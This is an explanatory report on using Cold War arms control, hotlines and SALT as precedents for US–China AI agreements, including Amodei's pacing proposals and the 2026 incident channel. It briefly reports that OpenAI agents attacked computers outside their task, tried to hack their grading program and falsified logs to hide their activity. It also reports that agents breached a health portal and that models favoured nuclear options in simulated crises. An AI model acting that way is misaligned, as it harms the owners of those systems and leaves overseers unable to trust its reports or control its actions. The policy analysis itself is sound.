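# Cold War arms control as a precedent for competing and cooperating with China on AI

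## Who cites the Cold War as a model for AI policy towards China, and what do they claim?

People who cite the Cold War as a precedent for AI policy argue that the United States can compete with China for the lead in artificial intelligence and still make agreements with it about the few dangers that threaten both countries. They point to the decades after 1945, when Washington and Moscow armed against each other, backed opposite sides in regional wars and still negotiated limits on their nuclear weapons. A former American secretary of state, the head of a leading AI company and a retired Chinese officer have all made the comparison, for rather different purposes.

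In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues advise the American government to both compete and cooperate with China. They want it to extend its AI lead, because a longer lead would give it more time to manage the risks and more leverage in negotiations. They also want it to prepare the diplomacy for an international agreement and speed up work on verification technology, which would let two governments check on each other without trusting each other. On their account, the lead helps bring about the agreement, but critics of the Cold War precedent doubt this.

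### The nuclear rivalry in outline

In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, President Harry Truman sent the financier Bernard Baruch to the United Nations with a plan to hand all such weapons to an international authority. The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, rejected it, and the Soviet Union had its own bomb by 1949. The two countries then raced for superiority, and their arsenals grew to more than 60,000 weapons at their heights, according to *The Path to AI Arms Control*, by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison (2023). Kissinger had negotiated with Moscow as national security adviser and secretary of state under President Richard Nixon, and Allison is a political scientist at Harvard.

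Both governments came to rely on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable damage in return. Kissinger and Allison stress that this takes will as well as weapons, since a threat the enemy does not believe will not stop him. The weapons also had to survive a surprise attack, so planners spread them over submarines, bombers and land-based missiles. By the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American intelligence estimated that even after a successful American first strike, the Soviet reply might kill 62 million Americans. When Nixon took office in 1969, Kissinger concluded that strategies from the years of American superiority no longer fitted the facts, because the two sides were approaching parity, a rough equality of strategic forces that both recognise. Strategists called the result mutual assured destruction, meaning that each country could destroy the other, whoever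 struck first.

Arms control means that states agree to limit weapons or their use while remaining rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union informally agreed not to interfere with each other's surveillance. They stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere in 1963, limited missile defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, and limited missile launchers through the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). They worked together to keep other states from getting nuclear weapons, chiefly through the 1968 Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. They also adopted confidence-building measures, such as the 1963 hotline, which reduce misunderstanding without limiting any capability.

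### Kissinger, détente and a Chinese officer

Kissinger and Allison apply this history to AI because they see two dominant powers in both cases, as there were in the early nuclear age. In 2023, they argued that only the United States and China had the researchers, institutes and computing capacity to train the most advanced models, which gave the two governments a short period in which to settle rules between themselves. They urged President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping to meet privately that November and explain how each judged the dangers, what his government was doing about them and how it kept its companies from exporting those dangers. American and Chinese scientists would then form an advisory group modeled on track two diplomacy. Such diplomacy consists of unofficial talks between private experts from rival countries, some with access to their governments. In the longer run,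 Kissinger and Allison wanted an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The article's proposals are modest, despite the "arms control" in its title, because the two men see important differences between AI and nuclear weapons. They argue that governments built the bomb, whereas private companies are building AI and will give too little weight to the national interest. AI also advances too fast for talks that last decades. A bigger problem for the precedent is that adversaries could count missiles and warheads, while progress in AI takes place in people's minds and in laboratories. They write that nuclear limits emerged where checking was feasible, but they name no quantity that the two governments should limit in AI and no method for verifying a limit. They also dismiss the boldest ideas of 2023, including Elon Musk's proposed six-month pause, as repeats of nuclear-age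 schemes that failed. In their view, no great power has ever given up a technology that a competitor might use against it.

In *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?*, published in The National Interest, Anthony De Luca-Baratta takes détente, the easing of Cold War tension in the 1970s, as his model. Nixon signed the ABM Treaty and the first SALT agreement in Moscow in 1972 while American forces were fighting Soviet-aligned North Vietnam. De Luca-Baratta infers that the agreements rested on a few common interests and did not require friendship. His favourite example is the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, which the superpowers founded that same year for joint scientific work. He proposes that Washington and Beijing jointly fund a similar institute for alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, or at least fund research at home and hold yearly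 conferences. He expects espionage to be a minor problem because the older institute did no secret work and most alignment research appears in journals.

Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel of the People's Liberation Army, credits professional contact between the American and Soviet militaries with keeping the Cold War from turning nuclear. In *US and China should learn from the Cold War*, he wants Beijing and Washington to seek a strategic equilibrium in cyber operations, AI and space. He counts SALT and the ABM Treaty as confidence-building measures, a looser use of the term than the one above, since both limited weapons. But he warns that the geography is different now. Washington and Moscow had clearly defined spheres of influence and could stay out of each other's way, whereas the American and Chinese navies meet in waters that China regards as its own. Rules for avoiding accidents presuppose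 that both sides accept the encounters, but for two decades, he recalls, the Americans asked for such rules and the Chinese replied that the encounters should stop.

### Amodei's two essays

The most detailed use of the precedent comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that in January 2026 Amodei still thought it impossible to slow AI down, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. In June he published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, on the mismatch between fast technology and slow institutions. The Decoder drew the Cold War comparison in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, before Amodei offered a plan for agreement with China on 12 September.

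Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for his change of mind. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. He believes this process has been speeding up the field since about the summer of 2026. Analysts at Fudan University, summarising Anthropic's argument, describe a point at which new generations of models would no longer depend on human research cycles and governments might lose their chance to intervene. His other reason is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program grading it. He fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could be able to take over the entire internet.

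He proposes pacing frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. He says he rejected the idea in 2023 because models then could not deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from them in the extra time. But he thinks a year or two spent studying today's models would be worthwhile. This also weakens De Luca-Baratta's reassurance about spies, because much of the material for safety research now lies inside models that companies have every reason to guard.

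Amodei's plan has three steps, though he does not insist on a strict order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators employee-like access to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic has committed itself to this, and Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevents such agreements. Third, democratic and authoritarian governments would coordinate to the extent that they can do so and can verify each other's compliance.

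*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a commentary in The New Indian Express, describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons up to a pause in all AI development. The third level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, for which Amodei offers SALT as the model. SALT capped launchers but left the United States and the Soviet Union armed and competing, and a speed limit would similarly let the United States and China keep developing AI. The commentator objects that a satellite can count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks like any other from outside. Amodei partly concedes this, saying that companies or governments might game a limit on inputs, chiefly compute (the computing power, mostly specialised chips, used to train and run AI models).

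Amodei is more hopeful about the bioweapons ban than about the speed limit. The blog A Plebe's Site, in *Silly* (2026), quotes him as hoping that President Donald Trump and Xi would agree on the ban when they met later that September. The blogger thinks it suicidal to depend on an enemy's promise that nobody could check. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), in *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), reports that Amodei told CBS the military advantages of getting ahead were so large that he did not know whether a shared speed limit was possible, though he thought the two sides should try.

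Amodei also spends a good deal of the September essay warning against naivety. If democracies held back because they believed China would do the same, and China then broke its word, he warns, AI might be powerful enough to give China geopolitical dominance. *狠踩大陸AI發展？*, an article on the Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News), lists his proposals. He would sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, stop its companies from training models on the outputs of American ones without permission (distillation), and protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He thinks democracies should slow down only as far as they can without losing their lead.

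*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) deals mainly with American law. It sketches legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Amodei compares the speed limit to the control rods that keep a reactor's chain reaction from running away, and that people would use the wait to study the new model. Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait, which does not apply to safety work, and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

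Amodei also puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months. If a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed the next American model by the same amount and Chinese companies did not wait, one delay would use up between a sixth and a half of the lead, and a few in succession could erase it. A speed limit in American law alone therefore depends on either widening the lead by other means or persuading China to adopt a similar limit, and Amodei asks for both. He welcomes the channel for warnings about AI incidents that the two governments agreed to set up in September, and he wants export controls to stay. He does not at present want the top rung of his ladder, a pause in AI development, which he writes would be "both infeasible and undesirable".

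### Replies from Beijing and elsewhere

Chinese officials and state media responded mainly to the passages on containment in Amodei's September essay. The Global Times, a state newspaper, called the essay a Cold War script, turning the comparison Amodei had offered as a model for agreement into an accusation. The Singapore newspaper 联合早报 (Lianhe Zaobao), in *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争*, reports the foreign ministry's milder answer that all countries should take part in governing AI. It also interviewed Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who grants that Amodei's restrictions can have legitimate grounds in security and intellectual property, but expects them to turn into competition policy if they come to be judged by whether they delay China. He advises starting with a few risks that neither side wants and that both can verify, which is close to the bottom rungs of Amodei's ladder.

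Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter to The Straits Times, thinks that Amodei's case for export controls may be sound. But he argues that SALT drew on a vulnerability both sides recognised, and that a government is unlikely to negotiate with someone who has just called it a grave danger.

The commentator in The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models the AI race as a game between two players. The outcome depends on four quantities: the gap in capability, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. Depending on their values, both players pause, both race, both want to pause but fear the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. The commentator places Amodei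 in the last scenario, because Amodei assumes that China will not stop and wants export controls to shut it out. In the model, however, the laggard stops sprinting once it sees a catastrophe as harmful to itself, and a chip shortage does not have that effect. Such a simple model proves little about Beijing, but it does highlight how much any agreement depends on whether Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI.

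Freedom Bunker reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, that if only companies with large legal teams could meet the rules, incumbents would be able to write them and shut out new competitors. Amodei answers that Anthropic has applied his principles to itself first, and has lost time and revenue by doing so.

### The argument as premises

Written out, the reasoning that these authors share, some more explicitly than others, goes like this:

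1. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, and they nevertheless agreed to limit weapons that each of them feared.
2. They could do so because certain conditions held. They shared a danger that neither could escape alone, the limits applied to objects that one could count, each side had means of checking on the other, and their forces were in rough balance.
3. AI, as the United States and China now develop it, meets enough of those conditions.
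4. So the United States can try to stay ahead of China in AI and still reach agreements with it against catastrophic dangers.

The treaties support the first premise. The second is a causal claim based on a single rivalry, and the record supports some parts of it better than others. The 1963 treaty fits the condition on verification well. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance, but allowed underground tests because nobody could reliably detect those. The condition on balance fits less well. The test ban came years before parity, and Kissinger and Allison themselves note that the two powers found common interests while each was still doing all it could to gain superiority. Rough balance may have been necessary for limits on the main missile forces but not for narrower agreements.

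The third premise depends mostly on what counts as "enough", which varies with the kind of agreement. A hotline for warnings needs little more than a common danger. A ban on AI-made bioweapons would also need some way to detect violations. A SALT-style limit on the speed of AI development would need every condition on the list, including something to count. Supporters make their strongest case on the common danger. The blog Continuations adds a common economic benefit, arguing that companies have yet to absorb what current models can do, so a negotiated slowdown would let revenue catch up with investment and give China time to build up demand at home.

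The conclusion then conflicts with the fourth condition, because a country that tries to widen its lead is working against a balance. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to refuse any pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and wants Washington to be ready to threaten what he calls "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, the writer Sebastian Mallaby goes further and suggests that somewhat stronger Chinese AI might steady the rivalry, since the only atomic bombs used in war were dropped while the United States had a monopoly. One war is weak evidence, and the United States kept its monopoly for four more years without using the bomb again.

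## What did the 1963 hotline do, and is the US–China AI channel like it?

A hotline requires less of two rivals than any other Cold War arrangement, because neither side gives up weapons or admits inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for warnings about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have likened the new channel to a Cold War "red telephone". Both are meant to keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. But Washington and Moscow had a much clearer idea of the accidents they might have to explain than Washington and Beijing have today.

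### The line between Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President John F. Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had no quick way of writing to each other. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October, which offered a way to end the crisis, took nearly twelve hours to reach Washington in full. Before Kennedy had answered it, Moscow radio broadcast a second, harsher message, and his advisers had to guess which reflected Soviet policy. The Soviet embassy in Washington sent its cables by commercial telegraph. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, quotes the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who remembered praying that the messenger would go straight to the Western Union office without stopping to chat with a girl.

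On 20 June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum in Geneva setting up a "direct communications link" for use in an emergency. Each promised that any message it received would promptly reach its head of government. In an annex, they specified a telegraph cable from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. The link opened on 30 August.

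The 1963 hotline used teletype machines, which print text typed far away, rather than telephones. The American machines were in the Pentagon, across the river from the White House. Each side wrote in its own language and the other translated. Writing was slower than speech, but it left an exact record and gave leaders time to think before they answered.

The hotline had its first serious test on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to President Lyndon Johnson that day, and the two exchanged about twenty messages in six days. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, which Israel said it had mistaken for an Egyptian vessel. Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards the ship. Soviet observers could have taken this for American entry into the war, so he told Kosygin over the hotline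 that the planes were only going to investigate, and Kosygin passed this on to Egypt. Two days later, Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

The security scholar Erica Lonergan writes in War on the Rocks (2026) that Washington used the line again during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. That October, Washington also put its forces on worldwide alert to warn Moscow off, so the line did not replace older and riskier ways of signaling. It is hard to say how much the line contributed to peace because, as Ruhl points out, most crisis messages remain secret and nobody can rerun a crisis without the hotline.

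### The agreements of 1971 and 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union did not list the events that called for a message until the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, signed in Washington on 30 September 1971. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The government that owned the weapon had to do all it could to make it harmless. Each would also report unidentified objects on its missile warning systems, or interference with those systems, if they could create such a risk. Each would announce in advance any missile test that would go beyond its own territory towards the other. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, either government could ask the other for information. Urgent messages were to go mainly over the 1963 line, and the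 two governments agreed the same day to add satellite circuits to it.

The Incidents at Sea agreement, signed in Moscow on 25 May 1972, set rules for US and Soviet ships that shadowed each other at close quarters, without requiring either navy to give up ships. Ships watching the other side's vessels had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships, or shine searchlights on their bridges. Both sides would normally give three to five days' warning of exercises that endangered ships or aircraft. They would also report collisions through their naval attachés and meet every year to review how the rules were working.

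The Cold War line later covered software too. War on the Rocks traces a path from the hotline to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two governments agreed to set up in 1987. In 2013 they extended the centers' work to crises in information technology, including cyber crises. On 31 October 2016, President Barack Obama used the hotline to warn President Vladimir Putin about cyber interference in the American election. This is probably the closest precedent for an AI warning, because the dispute concerned programs whose origin the other side could deny, as Moscow did.

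### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Officials from the Biden administration and China held one round of talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Two years later, President Donald Trump visited Beijing, and the following week the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI, as the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators wrote that summer that the United States wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

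The details came out of trade talks between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, held in New York in the days before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The talks lasted about eight hours, according to *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune. The American side proposed a dialogue through which each country could notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. China's Commerce Ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, places the dialogue under the existing mechanism for trade consultations, with He and Bessent in charge. The ministry also counts an exchange in September as the first session, but Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* describes the November talks as the first.

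Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September, and the two governments published the results separately. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. Each describes the channel in a single sentence, and the sentences match except for one term. The White House announced a channel "for SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence. Trump prefers that term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to use his term, but China's State Council wrote "AI incidents".

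The wording of an agreement on what to report would matter. Researchers usually keep "superintelligence" for systems that far surpass people, so a narrow reading of the American sentence would leave out the ordinary commercial agents that have caused the trouble so far. The two governments also dated the next exchange differently, with the White House promising it "by November 2026" and the State Council "in November 2026". The Commerce Ministry later settled on the end of that month. Military crisis communication runs on a separate track, which the two governments agreed to speed up at the same summit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

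Neither president had come seeking limits on AI. Trump had written that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control.

Bessent explained the American view in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the text that the Treasury released. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to have a direct channel through which either could promptly alert the other to serious incidents "involving its models". This is narrower than a general emergency line, since each government would mainly report on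 its own country's AI systems. He also told the audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

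Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour, three days after Washington had tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips. Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the two leaders agreed on minimum guardrails for managing AI safety, but the remarks in Global Times are less definite. Washington had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared. The two presidents expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

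### What counts as an incident?

The Tribune argues that the 1963 hotline worked because both sides understood what a nuclear incident looked like, whereas nobody has agreed on what an AI incident is. The history supports only part of this. Washington and Moscow opened their line without a list of incidents and first used it in earnest during a war fought with conventional weapons. They wrote the list in 1971, eight years after the line opened. So the lack of a definition in the AI channel's first months does not show that the channel will fail.

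The second half of the argument is stronger. Washington and Moscow could write their list because it concerned objects under military command. A government knew when it had lost a warhead or planned to test a missile, and the other government could often use radar to confirm what it was told. But private companies build most AI, as Kissinger and Allison noted, and a company may know that its AI agent has broken into someone's computers well before any official does.

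Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need technical staff. Triolo thinks a likely trigger for such a notice would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI, and thinks anything involving the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both leaders.

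These suggestions lead to different lists. Australia has reported that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. If an agent did the same in China and read some records without breaking anything, Triolo's rule would call for a warning, but Chan's might not.

Ruhl, who manages a fund for reducing catastrophic risks, proposed in 2024 to copy the 1971 agreement more closely. His AI version could include advance notice of large training runs and of new military systems that use AI, much as the superpowers announced missile tests. Companies plan training runs, so a government could require them to announce the runs without deciding what counts as an accident. But a rival could easily miss an unannounced training run, whereas an unannounced missile test shows up on radar.

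### A hospital network fails

Suppose a large Guangzhou hospital's computer network stops working one night. Doctors cannot open test results and ambulances have to go elsewhere. The technicians find an intruder that writes its own commands and, whenever they block it, changes its approach faster than a person could. They conclude that it is an AI agent. Its traffic comes from rented servers in Virginia and Singapore, which proves little, since anyone can rent a server.

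The channel is clearly useful if an American company recognises the agent as its own. The company tells the American government, which alerts Beijing, presumably through the Treasury, since Bessent leads the dialogue. A useful message would include the time the agent escaped, the addresses it used, its task, the best way to block it and whether the company had shut it down. This is close to what each superpower promised in 1971 to do if it had an accident with one of its own weapons.

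If no company comes forward, Chinese officials have to contact the Americans, probably through He Lifeng's office. They could send the hospital's logs, the server addresses and copies of the agent's commands, and ask whether any American company recognised them. Bessent's description of the channel covers alerts about a country's own models but does not mention requests for information, which the 1971 agreement expressly allowed. American officials would then ask the companies to search their records, which might work if the agent ran on a company's own service. If somebody had instead downloaded a model whose weights are public and run it on rented machines, the developer would have no records to search, and the model could be Chinese as easily as American.

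The search could also take days. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI had its own records to work with, but according to its August 2026 technical report, it did not discover that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. VOA reports that the agents also falsified logs to hide their activity, so evidence that China sent to Washington in a similar case might be false. In a nuclear crisis, a missile fired from another continent gave only about half an hour's warning, but its track at least showed where it came from.

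After all these calls, Beijing might still not know who had started the agent, whether they had meant to harm the hospital or whether copies were running elsewhere. If Washington replied that no company recognised the agent, Beijing could not tell whether Washington was ignorant or lying. Johnson's message about the *Liberty* was easier to believe, because Soviet observers could watch what the planes did next. An AI warning could sometimes be checked in the same way. If Washington announced that a company would shut its agent down at a certain hour, and the attack on the hospital stopped then, Chinese officials would have good reason to believe the rest of the message.

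If the hospital had been in a third country, neither government would have promised to tell anyone there. The Tribune raises this complaint on behalf of countries outside the arrangement. It cites a declaration, launched at the United Nations in September and initially signed by 22 leaders, asking governments to report serious AI incidents to one another. Neither the United States nor China signed it. But according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry calls the United Nations the main channel for governing AI and presents the talks with Washington as a contribution to that effort.

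### Secrets and unanswered calls

A more helpful warning also reveals more about the country that sends it. To explain how an agent got into the hospital, Washington might have to describe a flaw in software that American hospitals also use, or reveal that a company has an unreleased model and what that model can do. The company would worry about lawsuits and competitors. If the agent belonged to an intelligence service, the government would have a strong reason to keep quiet. VOA quotes Triolo as saying that the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but would last only if the two sides found a way to protect sensitive information. The naval officers who dealt with collisions under the 1972 agreement had less of this problem, because both crews had usually seen the same event.

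A channel also needs somebody to answer it. China and the United States have had a line between their capitals since 1998 and a telephone link between their militaries since 2008. On 1 April 2001, when only the first existed, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died and the American crew had to land on the island. American diplomats later said that Chinese officials had left their calls unanswered for hours. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but the Chinese side refused. Ruhl gives the balloon as an example of China's habit of ignoring crisis lines, but he also notes that in 2020, when Chinese commanders feared an American attack, General Mark Milley reportedly used the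 military link to reassure them.

Both bad cases involved aircraft near or over one side's territory, and the governments were blaming each other in public. Zhou Bo's explanation of the naval dispute may apply here, since a friendly call about a surveillance plane comes close to accepting that the plane should be there. Chinese officials may find it easier to answer a call about a runaway program, because doing so would concede nothing about the South China Sea. They may be slower to call about a Chinese program, since that would mean admitting a fault.

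The link to trade talks could help or hurt the AI channel. Bessent and He meet often and have business that neither wants to interrupt, which makes an unanswered call less likely. But the trade truce between their countries runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and if it collapsed, the AI dialogue could end too. The 1963 hotline did not depend on trade talks, and its operators kept exchanging test messages however bad relations became.

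### Confidence-building and the case against signing

Lonergan mainly argues in War on the Rocks that the AI dialogue and channel are confidence-building measures, not arms control. They do not restrain either country's work on AI, change the balance of power between them, or include verification or enforcement. She thinks this is an advantage at present, because great powers have shown little interest in new limits since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. The United States and China still have good reason to avoid a war that neither wants. She points to research in which some language models, including China's DeepSeek, tended to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises, and to a false AI-generated intelligence report that nearly started a war between the two countries in the spring of 2026.

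She does not expect too much from such measures. Governments can drop them easily, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. Negotiating them can also become an end in itself. But she sees a benefit even when a country stops its usual notifications, because this gives its rivals an early warning. Her argument only partly fits the channel as Bessent describes it. Most of her examples concern armed forces and nuclear decisions, while he speaks of incidents with either country's models and leads a dialogue under a trade mechanism. The separate talks on military communications may matter more for the dangers she describes.

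The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, wrote its commentary *AI Dialogue with China* before the two governments agreed on the channel. It supports talks with China but opposes any formal agreement that would limit American AI. It expects such limits to suffer from the problems of two earlier treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the main naval powers' battleship tonnage, but Japan left the system in 1934 and built freely, while the others had planned their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street argues that cheating on AI limits would be hard to detect and that counting a model's parameters would not track its capability. It also objects to a finance ministry setting technical standards for AI safety.

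The two historical examples are sound, but both are agreements to limit weapons. In the agreements closest to the AI channel, which were also signed, the two superpowers promised to send messages and to keep their ships at a distance. If Moscow had broken the 1971 agreement by hiding an accident, Washington would have missed a warning that it would not have received without the agreement anyway, and keeping its own word would not have set it back in the arms race. The title's advice to sign nothing is therefore broader than the examples justify. It would rule out a written list of incidents, which both governments need so that officials know when to call.

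The Cold War record gives some support to R Street's fear that talks will drift into limits. The 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents came out of the SALT negotiations, and the two governments signed the first SALT agreement eight months later.

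## How did the United States and the Soviet Union come to limit missiles and missile defences?

When people cite the Cold War as a model for AI, they usually mean agreements that, unlike the hotline, required each side to give something up. On 26 May 1972 in Moscow, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty, which nearly abolished missile defences, and the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of missile launchers for five years. As recently as 1967, the Soviet premier had refused to set a date for talks and found the American case against missile defences rather odd.

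### Kosygin at Glassboro

President Johnson raised the subject of limiting missiles and missile defences in a secret letter to Kosygin on 21 January 1967. The Soviet Union was building a missile defence around Moscow, and Congress was pressing Johnson to build one too and to add weapons that could get through the Soviet system. If he gave in, he wrote, Moscow would feel compelled to respond in kind, and the two countries would incur "colossal costs" without becoming safer. Perkovich's *No Losers* traces the process that led to SALT and the ABM Treaty back to this letter.

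Johnson and Kosygin met that June in Glassboro, New Jersey, two weeks after they used the hotline during the Arab-Israeli war. Over lunch on the first day, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara explained to Kosygin why missile defences were destabilising. The National Security Archive (2021), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, describes Kosygin as "bemused".

*Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* records Kosygin's objections, which were reasonable. He thought the runaway growth of offensive weapons caused far more tension than defences did, and he would discuss defences only as part of the whole arms race. He also complained that McNamara had taken a commercial view of the problem in a speech that called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. Johnson assured him that the United States wanted to discuss both kinds of weapon,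 and two days later asked when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives. Kosygin answered that he saw little chance of progress while the war in Vietnam went on and the Middle East remained unsettled. This was linkage, which means making progress on one issue depend on the rival's behaviour on another, and Nixon would soon try it on the Soviet Union.

British ministers also failed to persuade Kosygin. In another conversation that the National Security Archive has published, they told him that new defensive weapons lead to further offensive ones. He replied that he understood the technicalities and the cost, and was giving his own view of a very important question.

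### Why a defence could provoke a build-up

The American argument for limiting missile defences starts from deterrence. If each country relies on its ability to retaliate, then anything that stops its warheads from arriving weakens its protection, whatever the other side's reasons for building it. Most people would share Kosygin's first reaction, since an interceptor destroys only incoming warheads and seems to threaten nobody.

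Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles with three warheads each, and its rival has 200 interceptors that can each stop at most one warhead. At least 2,800 of the 3,000 warheads will get through, so the first country has no reason to build more missiles. If the rival expands its defences to 2,000 interceptors, only 1,000 warheads are sure to get through. To be certain of delivering 2,800 again, the first country needs 4,800 warheads, which means building 600 more missiles.

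Planners worried even more about what would happen after a surprise attack. If a first strike destroyed nine-tenths of the 1,000 missiles, the survivors would carry 300 warheads. A perfect defence with 200 interceptors would let 100 through, and one with 2,000 would stop them all. A large defence therefore looks most threatening when its owner also has many accurate missiles, because that country might hope to strike first and then stop the weakened retaliation. Each side also had to order new missiles years before it knew how well the other's defence would work, so it was safer to assume that the defence would work well.

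Interceptors can miss, and an attacker can add decoys to confuse them. These weaknesses made a defence less useful to its owner but did little to reassure the rival. Cost was another problem, and McNamara's remark about it had annoyed Kosygin. If an extra warhead costs less than the interceptor needed to stop it, the country building the defence spends more than its rival and ends up facing more warheads. If interceptors were cheaper than warheads, a defence might be worth building. Perkovich thinks physics and economics still favour the attacker.

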